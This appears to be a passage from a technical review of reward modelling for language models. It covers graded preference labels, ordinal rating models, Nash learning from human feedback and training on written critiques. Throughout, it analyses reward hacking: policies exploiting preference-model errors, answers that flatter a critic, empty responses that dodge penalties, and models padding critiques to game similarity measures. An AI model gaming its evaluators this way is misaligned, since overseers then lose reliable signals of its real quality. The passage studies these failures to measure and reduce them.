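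Liu, Pan and colleagues compared reward models trained on labels with two, three and five levels, and on the exact probabilities. Finer labels made the reward models more accurate, on data like the training data and on different data. Adding a certain proportion of tied pairs also improved accuracy. These tests measured only the reward models' accuracy, not how a policy behaves when trained on their scores.

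### Learning the boundaries between levels

Someone still has to decide that "slightly better" means 75%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the boundaries between levels from the data. Its labels run from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), and six thresholds divide the possible score differences into seven ranges, one for each label. The model allows for noise, so a given difference makes some labels more likely than others but doesn't determine the label. For example, if the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and the first response's score is 2 higher than the second's, the probabilities are 27% for +3, 35% for +2, 20% for +1, 11% for a tie and 8% for the negative labels combined.

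Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together. If the model already puts every pair in the correct range, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor always reduces the loss, so they would grow without limit. The researchers prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds.

They trained three language models as reward models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, for 12 comparisons in total. Their best version, which assumes that the thresholds for "better" and "worse" mirror each other, beat all three existing ways of using graded labels in 7 of the 12. One existing method assigns a fixed probability to each level, much as Liu, Pan and colleagues do. It was the strongest of the three in some settings and the weakest in others.

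The result most relevant to gaming is that the graded model made smaller errors than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong response higher in 433 pairs, by an average of 3.83 points and in some cases by as much as 20. The graded model did so in 282 pairs, by an average of 0.50 points and never by more than 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that a large, confident error can badly mislead a policy during reinforcement learning.

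Part of the reduction in errors may be only a change of scale, since scores have no natural scale and the penalty on thresholds favours a small one. If the graded model's correct gaps between scores shrank as much as its errors did, GRPO would undo the change when it divided by the standard deviation. Comparing the errors with the typical gap between scores would show how much of the improvement is real.

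The researchers also tested damaged labels. Shifting every label by one level barely affected accuracy because the thresholds could move to compensate. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no measurable harm. Neither test resembles a shared bias, which would alter the scores themselves.

Viswanathan and colleagues describe this kind of model as structurally identical to a reward model with discrete outputs. That is true of its predictions about pairs, but the model still gives each response a continuous score and applies the thresholds only to the difference between two scores. A policy trained on it can therefore still gain from tiny score differences between equally good answers, unless a developer adds a further step. Afsharrad and colleagues test how well the reward models predict preferences, but higher accuracy did not reliably mean a better policy in the experiments on DPO.

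### A distribution over ratings

The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen et al., 2026) reads one response and assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed, ordered scale. Training increases the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. Zap and colleagues compared actions in nearly the same way, but they counted a tie as half a win, while Chen et al. give no credit for a tie. If the preferred response has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the ratings 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected one has 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the preferred response scores 0.38 under Chen et al.'s rule and 0.555 under Zap and colleagues' rule.

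A spread-out distribution can show that the model is uncertain or that raters disagreed, which a single score would hide. The fixed scale also keeps scores from growing without limit. But because ties count for nothing, training pushes preferred responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, even when a rater saw almost no difference between them. That could make the model more sensitive to small differences.

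A second training method adds the labels "good", "normal" and "bad", which tie parts of the rating scale to absolute quality. Two bad responses should then both get low ratings, whereas an ordinary comparison determines only the difference between their ratings. GRPO would remove much of this benefit because it subtracts the group's average rating.

The largest gains came without these labels. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best of the other models listed. Adding the quality labels lowered the average to 73.9. When RewardBench is excluded, the labels raised the average from 68.5 to 68.9. Chen et al. consider that benchmark contaminated because some models may have seen its data in training. All these figures measure agreement with known preferences or correct answers. The model also combines its ratings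 into a continuous score, so a policy trained on it would still receive a scalar reward.

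## Training toward a response that no alternative reliably beats

Clusters, thresholds and rating scales all start with a score for each output, but another group of methods never fits one. These methods treat the comparison as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the preferred response wins. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When both players use this policy, the game is at a Nash equilibrium, because neither can win more often by switching to another.

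### Christiano's minimax proposal

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that comparisons are easier to judge and also considers what an agent trained on them ends up optimising. If the comparisons are consistent, the agent moves towards the best response. If they are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, he proposes the minimax equilibrium instead. This is the policy with the highest possible win rate against its strongest opponent. Because both players have the same options, it wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent.

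A single model can play both sides. Each training step samples two responses from the current policy, compares them, and changes the policy so that the first side wins more often, treating the second as fixed. Changing both sides at once would achieve nothing, because a policy always wins exactly half its games against itself. Christiano says this procedure reaches the equilibrium if it converges, though it may not converge.

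For any alternative to a response that the equilibrium uses, there is an opponent against which the original response does better than the alternative. Christiano is broadly satisfied with this protection against replacement. He calls the equilibrium the only solution that could be sensible for such preferences, but adds that being the only candidate doesn't make it sensible.

### A cycle of three responses

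Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. If they compare each pair equally often, A wins 65% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 35%. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses in that order, with scores of about 0.42, 0 and −0.42:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 70% |
| B beats C | 60% | 40% |
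| C beats A | 60% | 40% |

The fitted scores get two of the three pairs backwards, because no scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A policy that maximises these scores always answers A, and one that always answers C beats it 60% of the time.

The equilibrium has to win half its games against each response. Against A, C wins 60% of the time, 10 points above even, and B wins 10% of the time, 40 points below even. For these differences to balance, C must be four times as common as B. Against B, A wins 90% of the time, 40 points above even, and C wins 40% of the time, 10 points below even, so C must also be four times as common as A. The probabilities are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. Against C, A is 10 points below even and B is 10 points above, which cancel because A and B are equally common.

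C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and B loses so heavily to A that a small share of A is enough to make B a poor reply. B is the weakest response on average, but the equilibrium still includes it because nothing else beats C.

No opponent can exploit the equilibrium policy, but it does not have the highest average win rate. Against an opponent that picks A, B and C equally often, it wins 50% of games, while always answering A wins 60%.

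*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that cycles can appear even when every rater is consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. However, the percentages in the example above could not come from consistent raters alone. A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the percentages could total at most 200, but they total 210.

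*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) suggests that comparisons on general qualities such as safety and truthfulness mostly follow a consistent order, while comparisons on brevity and style produce the cycles. If so, handling cycles correctly would do little to stop a policy from winning with fabricated or unsafe answers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start by prompting a language model to choose between two responses, then train it further on human choices. The preference model can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it does not compute its prediction from a separate score for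 each response.

It should also depend less on which responses raters compared. In the three-response example, if nobody had compared A with B, a Bradley-Terry fit would rank B first and A last, even though no preference had changed. A preference model with enough data would still learn the correct probability for each pair that raters saw. Munos and colleagues note that with limited data, the model's accuracy also depends on where the data came from.

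Another example has three groups of people, each with one strong preference and otherwise indifferent, whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability. If one group shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35%, the equilibrium moves to 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximises Bradley-Terry scores always gives the same response, and a slight change in group sizes in the other direction makes it switch entirely to a different one.

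The policy with the higher average score can have the lower win rate, even when preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose Bradley-Terry scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20, where the policy must give the worst response twice as often as the best. A policy that gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average score of 0.69, but it wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first policy.

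### The regularised game and the Nash-MD update

As in ordinary training on human preferences, a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. If π is one player's policy, π′ the other's and μ the starting policy, the first player's payoff is

P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, μ) + τ × KL(π′, μ)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. In the three-response example, with a uniform starting policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy chooses A 39% of the time, B 13% and C 48%. Always answering C beats this policy about 53% of the time. The 50% guarantee therefore holds only when the penalty is included, and a policy far from the starting one can still win more than half of the actual comparisons against the equilibrium policy.

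Their algorithm, Nash-MD, finds the equilibrium in repeated steps. Each step first builds an opponent by blending the current policy with the starting one, then favours the responses that beat this opponent:

opponent(y) ∝ current(y)^(1 − ητ) × start(y)^(ητ)

new(y) ∝ opponent(y) × e^(η × win rate of y against the opponent)

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and η is the step size. If the three responses start with equal probabilities, their win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. With η = 1, one step changes the probabilities to 37%, 30% and 33%. A gains the most at first, but once B makes up less than a sixth of the opponent's responses, C has a higher win rate than A and starts to catch up. The reward for a response changes with the policy, as it does with win rates inside a sampled group.

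Without the blending, the policy may keep circling the equilibrium. Given blending and step sizes that shrink at the right rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, which language models do not do.

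### The summarisation experiment

In 2023, Munos and colleagues tested neural versions of the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They varied the opponent used in training, from the current policy to the fixed starting model. The best version trained against a blend of the two that was close to the current policy. It beat every other model in the table, including one trained on reward-model scores, which it beat 59.8% of the time. The version trained against the current policy alone beat the score-trained model 48.9% of the time.

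The version trained only to beat the starting model won just 14.8% of comparisons with the score-trained model. It even beat the starting model less often than the score-trained model did, 94.3% against 99.0%. This may be because the policy has little left to learn from once nearly every response wins. The policy may also have exploited the preference model's errors. The table compares only finished models, which is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

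Munos and colleagues do not claim that their method is better than training on scores. They did not tune each method separately, and their preference model and reward model may have differed in quality.

### Tests with cyclic and noisy preferences

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) leave out the preference model as well. Their method, SPO, queries the judge directly, and the reward for each attempt is its win rate against the policy's 10 to 100 most recent attempts. They compared SPO with a reward model that they kept retraining on fresh comparisons. A computer made the judgements in both cases.

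With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while the policy trained with a reward model typically settled on a single option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved across a plane, and the judge's preferences about its final direction were also cyclic. During training, the robot swept through every direction. SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, but the practical algorithm returns only the one that does best on validation data.

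SPO learned as well as the reward-model approach or better when the judge followed the task's true reward. When the researchers reversed some judgements at random, SPO matched that approach on some tasks and did clearly worse on others. A reward model averages over many comparisons, which cancels some random errors, and SPO has no such step.

Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently lowered performance, much as collecting all the comparisons at the start had harmed the Pong agents. SPO had access to the judge throughout, and the researchers never tested it with a frozen or systematically biased one. Its results therefore don't show whether an equilibrium method resists gaming better when both methods depend on an outdated model.

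### Successors since 2025

Recent theory has focused on making the final policy usable. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that averaging over every earlier policy would mean storing and running all those language models, and proposes an algorithm whose last policy converges. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in plain self-play and adds a stabilising step. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to image generators.

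Practical versions of these algorithms can reintroduce numerical scores. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, a method from 2024. This version samples several responses, adds one from a stronger teacher model, and has a language model rate each response separately. It then pairs responses whose ratings differ by a large enough margin and trains on the pairs with the DPO loss. The procedure therefore uses numerical scores in two places, the language model's ratings and DPO's implicit reward. Tsai and colleagues say that the theory's guarantees do not carry over to this procedure.

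In their 2024 experiments, three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instructions. A Mistral model's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Leaving out the teacher's responses was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, so much of the gain depended on having a stronger model's answers.

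Each result comes from a single run. GPT-4o also both rated the training responses and judged the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its preferences would appear to have improved. Replacing GPT-4o with open models as the rater preserved 62% of the Llama gain and 82% of the Mistral gain. A quirk of GPT-4o alone therefore probably doesn't explain all the improvement, although the open models may share some of its biases.

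### When an ordinal goal has an optimal policy

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study goals expressed as rankings of probability distributions over whole sequences of actions and observations. They call a policy optimal if no other policy does better from any situation the agent can reach.

A complete ranking without cycles does not guarantee a policy that is optimal at every point. One counterexample is a goal under which an agent judging from the start should always avoid a certain action, but an agent judging after one particular opening should take it. No policy can be optimal at both points.

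The missing condition is consistency. If B is at least as good as A, and each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions, the mixture containing A must not rank above the one containing B. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever the ranking is complete, free of cycles and consistent.

Restating the goal as expected total reward requires two further conditions, which come from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Mixing must never turn a strict preference into a tie. And if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C must be exactly as good as B. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples of goals that have optimal policies but no equivalent reward:

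- **An unacceptable event.** Any policy that risks the event ranks below every policy that does not, and policies that risk it differ only in how likely it is. Two outcomes of different quality therefore become equal once each carries a 10% chance of the event.
- **A tie-breaker.** Suppose brevity counts only between policies that are equally accurate. Two policies can differ in accuracy by an arbitrarily small amount, so any fixed weight on brevity would sometimes outweigh accuracy.

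If a designer represents an unacceptable event as a finite penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere will justify a small risk of that event. Comparing individual responses does not solve this, for the same reason that it favoured the treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills 10%.

Cyclic preferences fall outside the theorem. The three-response game still has an equilibrium because the policy can randomise, but no single response is optimal.

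### Errors in the preference model

Munos and colleagues mention "the potential to avoid reward hacking" as an advantage of optimising preferences directly, but they don't test it. For one kind of error, they have a good argument. The Bradley-Terry fit above scores A higher than C although raters prefer C to A, and a policy trained on those scores exploits the mistake. A pairwise model can represent all three preferences correctly.

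A pairwise model can still be wrong about what people prefer. Suppose a fourth response, G, games the preference model, which wrongly gives it a 55% chance of beating each of A, B and C. The model then predicts that nothing beats G, so the equilibrium is to answer G every time. A predicted chance of 51% would have the same effect. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to the same predictions is less vulnerable here than the equilibrium. It would still rank A first, because A's large advantage over B gives it an average win rate of 58%, compared with 55% for G.

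A different error reverses the result. Suppose the model gives G a 95% chance against A and B, but correctly gives C a 60% chance against G. The Bradley-Terry fit now ranks G first, and a policy that maximises its scores always answers G. The equilibrium policy answers G only 15% of the time, B 15% and C 69%. A single honest response that the model correctly prefers to G can therefore keep the policy from always answering G, if training finds that response. But a general bias, such as a preference for a confident tone, could favour G against every honest response.

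A KL penalty would reduce G's share in either case, but would also limit real improvements. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) say in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that preference models, like reward models, are unreliable on responses unlike their training data. They propose training objectives that use pessimistic estimates where the model is uncertain, and report "remarkable resilience to overoptimization" on summarisation and assistant tasks. Their approach also works with reward models, so the protection does not depend on replacing scores with a game.

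The experiments by Munos, Swamy and Tsai and their colleagues include no over-optimisation curve like the one Gao and colleagues measured for scores, so there is no measurement of whether equilibrium training delays the decline.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a different game to look for errors in preference models. One language model writes a response, and another is shown the response and writes an alternative on which several preference models disagree as much as possible. The first model learns to write responses that make such an alternative hard to find. People could then label the resulting comparisons and use them to correct the preference models. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, the trained pair produced more comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict than the untrained models did. Because the method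 relies on disagreement, it can miss mistakes that all the preference models share, as models trained on the same data may.

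## Training on written feedback without a score

A preference model can predict which of two responses people prefer, but it doesn't capture their reasons. A judge can give those reasons in written comments, which a language model can read. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, rank training methods by how much of a comment they retain. Methods that train the model on whole critiques retain the most. Others use comments to decide which answers to keep, or turn them into scores for single steps of reasoning. Comparisons retain the least, since they record only a preference between two responses.

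In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train on whole critiques instead of reducing them to scores, and claim that this avoids the risk of reward hacking.

### What a score leaves out

Luo and colleagues begin with three objections to scores. First, scores lose information. A critic may give 0.8 both to a correct answer that repeats itself and to a compact answer full of typos, although the two need different corrections. Second, ambiguous feedback such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score. Third, scales differ between tasks. Critics praise answers to easy mathematics problems far more readily than answers to hard programming tasks, so a model trained on both receives uneven rewards.

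GRPO already addresses much of the third complaint by normalising scores separately for each prompt. The first two are harder to answer, but they concern how much a policy can learn from feedback, not whether it can game the critic. A critic that calls a fabricated proof "clear, rigorous and correct" has given detailed, unambiguous feedback that is wrong.

### The feedback-conditional policy

The method trains a model to produce the kind of answer that would receive a given comment. In the offline stage, the starting policy answers a prompt and a critic comments on the answer. The researchers then put the comment in front of the prompt and train the model to produce that answer. Bad answers stay in the data, paired with comments such as "incoherent and incomplete". After training, a user puts praise in front of a new prompt, and the model produces an answer that fits the praise.

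Few answers in the data receive only praise. Luo and colleagues expect the model to combine what it has learned from mixed comments, much as an image generator trained on pictures of fruit and pictures of surfers can draw a surfing banana.

Critique fine-tuning, an earlier method, trains the model to write the comment when given the answer, the reverse of the feedback-conditional policy. With the same brief comments, critique fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on mathematics from 27.0% to 9.1%, while the offline feedback-conditional policy raised it to 28.8%.

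In the online stage, the model generates each answer conditioned on a positive comment drawn from a pool, and the critic then writes its own comment on the answer. The model trains on the answer paired with the critic's comment. If the model was conditioned on "correct and clear" but the critic writes "concise but wrong", it learns the answer as an example of "concise but wrong". The next round starts from the updated model.

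### The reward implied by praise

No score appears in this training step, but Luo and colleagues prove that conditioning on praise solves a scalar reward problem. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by its chance of receiving the praise, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ starting probability × P(praise given the answer)

This is exactly the policy that maximises

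average log P(praise given the answer) − KL divergence from the starting policy

The objective behind DPO has the same form. Here β is 1 and the score is the log probability of praise. The policy therefore has an implicit reward, although nobody calculates it.

Suppose three answers have starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the critic would praise them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their implicit rewards are −1.61, −0.69 and −0.11. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, and rescaling gives 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. An idealised online round repeats the multiplication from there. Now suppose that the critic is right about the first two answers, but the third merely flatters the critic and deserves no praise:

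| Rounds | First answer | Second | Third | Chance of praise | Chance of deserved praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 36% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 64% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 74% | 17% |

The critic's praise keeps rising, but the amount the answers deserve peaks after one round and then falls. This is over-optimisation against a critic's comments instead of a reward model's scores. After ten rounds, the policy gives the flattering answer 99% of the time. Running n rounds produces the same policy as optimising once with β = 1/n, so each round weakens the pull towards the starting policy.

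*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that satisfy the wording of a written criterion but not its intent, such as one that states "I have ensured safety" without any reasoning about safety.

The formula handles near-ties better than GRPO, which magnifies small differences. If the critic would praise two answers with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.91, one round of training changes the odds of the model giving one rather than the other by only about 1%. If the critic praises every correct answer and no incorrect one, the first round removes the incorrect answers and later rounds change nothing. Real training only approximates these results, because the model learns from a limited sample of answers and new comments rarely repeat the praise word for word.

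Other verbal methods also use a reward, whether implicit or explicit. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model sees feedback on its attempt, such as a runtime error, and predicts each word of the attempt again. Training then moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with it. The method has no explicit reward model, but training makes a word more likely when the feedback does, so the ratio of the word's probability with the feedback to its probability without it acts as a reward. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses an explicit numerical reward. The model revises its answer after a critique and learns to give the revised answer at the first attempt, but training weights each revision by an advantage estimated from that reward.

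### Results on mathematics and general reasoning

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-base on 251,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on general reasoning questions. For each answer, GPT-5-nano, acting as the critic, wrote one comment in the style of a casual user and another in the style of a professional reviewer, then gave a score from 0 to 10. The feedback-conditional policy was trained on the reviewer-style comments, while the GRPO baseline used the scores. Another baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), used only correct answers.

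| Training | Mathematics (five benchmarks) | General reasoning (three benchmarks) | Instruction-following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| RFT | 30.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 | 38.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 | 39.0 |

Comments therefore worked about as well as scores from the same critic. The feedback-conditional policy's lead of 0.3 points over GRPO on mathematics means little, since changing the number of prompts per round moved its average by 3.4 points. Under the less favourable setting, reviewers' comments gave an average of 35.3% and casual comments 32.8%, so even vague remarks were useful.

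The model learned to use the comments. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the offline policy answered 68.5% correctly when conditioned on praise and 17.1% when conditioned on harsh criticism. It could still give good answers when asked for them, even though it had also been trained on bad ones.

Luo and colleagues overstate how little their method needs when they say it requires no verifiers, scalar conversion or data filtering. In this experiment, the policy's training loss contained no scalar reward, but correctness labels and scores shaped the data. The critic's prompt included the reference answer so that GPT-5-nano could check the final result. For the offline data, the researchers discarded prompts whose eight sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer from each remaining prompt. They also used the scores to assemble the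 pool of praise.

The reference answer also makes the critic hard to fool about the correct result, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method would work with a critic who can be misled.

### The evidence on reward hacking

Luo and colleagues conclude from one graph that their feedback-conditional policy avoids the reward hacking often seen with scores. During online training, the scores GPT-5-nano gave rose sharply for both this policy and GRPO, and then GRPO's rose higher. The two methods had about the same accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks.

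GRPO's higher scores do not show that it was gaming them. GRPO trained on the scores and the other policy did not, so GRPO should score higher whether or not it is gaming. The scores also covered clarity, completeness and rigour, which the accuracy benchmarks do not measure, so some of GRPO's extra score may reflect better explanations. Gaming would have been more likely if accuracy had fallen while the scores rose, but GRPO ended with almost the same accuracy as the other policy.

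The graph also plots the wrong proxy for the feedback-conditional policy, which, according to the paper's equation, optimises the chance of praise. A fair test would track how often the critic praises each policy's answers and have a separate judge decide how often they deserve it. It would also need a critic with known weaknesses, like the reward models with a planted preference for hedging.

The new method produced the paper's closest example of gaming. When the researchers included praise from the pool that mentioned conciseness, answers grew shorter over the online rounds and training became unstable. They suggest a feedback loop, in which short answers receive comments about conciseness and training on those comments makes the next answers shorter still, until their length collapses. Removing all praise related to length solved the problem, and answers then grew steadily longer. The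 implicit reward predicts this loop, because "concise" is part of the praise and shorter answers are more likely to receive it. The researchers still had to notice the exploit and edit the feedback, just as a designer would have to correct a flawed score.

### Reward models that write text

Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, tested two known exploits, excessive length and blanket refusals. They trained a reward model to rewrite responses, using ordinary comparisons and no written comments. The model learns to turn the rejected response in each pair into the preferred one, and to repeat the preferred response when given it.

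Reinforcement learning can't use this text directly, so the researchers convert it into a score for each token. Each token gets +1 until the policy's response first differs from the reward model's version. From then on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written something else at that point, and 0 otherwise. If the policy writes "The meeting is on Monday" and the reward model writes "The meeting is on Friday", the first four words get +1 and the last gets −1.

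They compared this with PPO trained on an ordinary reward model. In their data on summarising conversations, the preferred summary was the longer one in 61% of pairs. After training with the ordinary reward model, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries 12% longer than before and won 54% of comparisons against its starting version. After training with token scores, its summaries were 1% shorter than before and it won 81% of comparisons.

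On safety prompts, the ordinary reward model pushed the policy towards refusing everything, and its score on a separate helpfulness measure fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With token scores, it fell only to −4.03, and the policy's answers were judged safer more often.

This is better evidence about gaming than the graph from Luo and colleagues, because the researchers knew what the exploits were and measured them separately from the training reward. But the results do not show that scalar rewards caused the gaming. When Zhou and colleagues added up the token scores to give each response a single number, summaries were 2% shorter than before training and the win rate was 78%, so nearly all of the benefit for length came from how the reward model was trained. Separate token scores mattered more for refusals, because helpfulness fell to −8.22 with the single number.

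Once the researchers removed the positive token scores, the remaining ones were easy to game. The 7-billion-parameter policy then gave empty responses 86% of the time, because an empty response avoids every penalty.

A reward model can also game its own training when the target is written feedback. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to human ones, and the model exploited the numerical measures of similarity. The first measure counted how many of the human critics' points the model covered. The model learned to write an excessive number of critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark results. A second measure also penalized irrelevant points, but during longer training the model repeated identical critiques.

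### Renewing a numerical proxy with comments

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) keep the scalar reward and use written comments to correct it. A proxy model scores the policy's outputs during training. When over-optimisation begins, the researchers pause training, collect an expert's comments on new outputs, and use them to update the proxy before continuing.

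They tried this on two tasks whose outputs can't be checked exactly. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert. In both, the proxy started as a copy of the model being trained. The expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100, and this score served as the gold reward.

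Training directly on the expert's scores, with up to about 100,000 judgements, raised the gold reward by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton report how much of this gain each cheaper method recovered:

| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
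| Fine-tuned on critiques, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The researchers updated the proxy's prompt with either a grading guide, which an expert model wrote from its critiques, or examples of expert grading. They checked the policy with about 100 expert judgements every 50 training steps and updated the proxy if the gold reward had fallen significantly. The first grading guide helped with stories, but later ones hardly raised the gold reward further. For research plans, updating the proxy with grading guides did no better than never updating it.

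Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better, and updating it at fixed intervals was enough. When the researchers restarted the policy from the beginning, proxies from the second and third updates recovered the full gain, but a proxy trained only on critiques of the starting policy's outputs did not. This need for fresh critiques fits the earlier finding that the Pong agents needed comparisons collected during training.

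In the experiment most relevant to gaming, Ye and Benton trained another proxy on the same amount of data but removed the words and used only the expert's scores. The policy began to over-optimise this proxy within 200 steps after every update. The proxy trained on whole critiques was much more robust, and they ran 800 steps between its updates. In this experiment, written feedback did delay over-optimisation, as measured by the gold reward.

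It is less clear why the proxy trained on the expert's comments did better. That proxy wrote a critique before scoring, while the one trained on scores gave a number immediately, so the advantage may have come from the comments themselves or from reasoning before each score. Testing a proxy that reasons but learns only from the expert's scores would help separate the two explanations. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

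In another comparison, the researchers showed the proxy the expert's comments without the scores, had it write its own assessments, and fine-tuned it on those. This recovered about 80% of the gain on stories, as much as training on the same amount of data with the scores included, so written comments from the expert were enough. The policy still optimised the proxy's scores with GRPO, and it still over-optimised them if the proxy went too long without an effective update.

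The gold reward is also not a definitive measure of a story's quality. Even when the policy trained directly on the expert's scores, its outputs eventually lost their variety, and the researchers had to decide by hand when to stop training. A policy that learned Claude Opus 4.1's preferences would also score well on this measure, whether or not human readers liked its stories.

### Faster learning and wrong comments

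Much of the case for written feedback is about efficiency. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's chocolate but wants more cherries, and records only "4/5", so the baker may have to bake many more cakes to find out that cherries were the problem. The post describes Feedback Descent, a method that revises a piece of text, such as a prompt or the written formula of a molecule, without training the model that edits it.

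In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best so far and explains the verdict. The winner is kept as the best version. Whichever version wins, the explanation is added to a list that the language model reads before its next attempt.

For molecules, the evaluator's score combines simulated binding strength with a measure of drug-likeness:

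score = binding strength − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness)

In the Stanford example, one molecule has a binding strength of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, so it scores 5.04. Another binds more strongly, at 7.1, but its drug-likeness is only 0.714, so it scores 4.24. The scores show only that the first is better overall. The detailed feedback adds that the first molecule lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps the second one bind, so adding an amine to the first is a promising next step.

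Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulations than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. But the written feedback only suggests what to change, and success is still measured by the simulator's score. If the simulator overrates a certain kind of molecule, a method that improves the score faster may also reach those molecules sooner. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports finding solutions to hard problems with a third of the attempts, but the same caution applies, and neither result measures gaming.

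Written feedback can lead to gaming even when the model's weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model edit essays while another gave comments and ratings. The ratings rose, but the quality as judged by people stayed the same or fell. The severity depended on the models' size and how much context they shared. Because the second model gave ratings as well as comments, the experiment doesn't show whether comments alone would have had the same effect.

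Tayal and colleagues warn that training a model on whole critiques can teach it to follow them even when they are wrong, and that an attacker who controls the feedback can manipulate the policy. They also note that there are no formal guarantees yet of when verbal feedback improves a policy.

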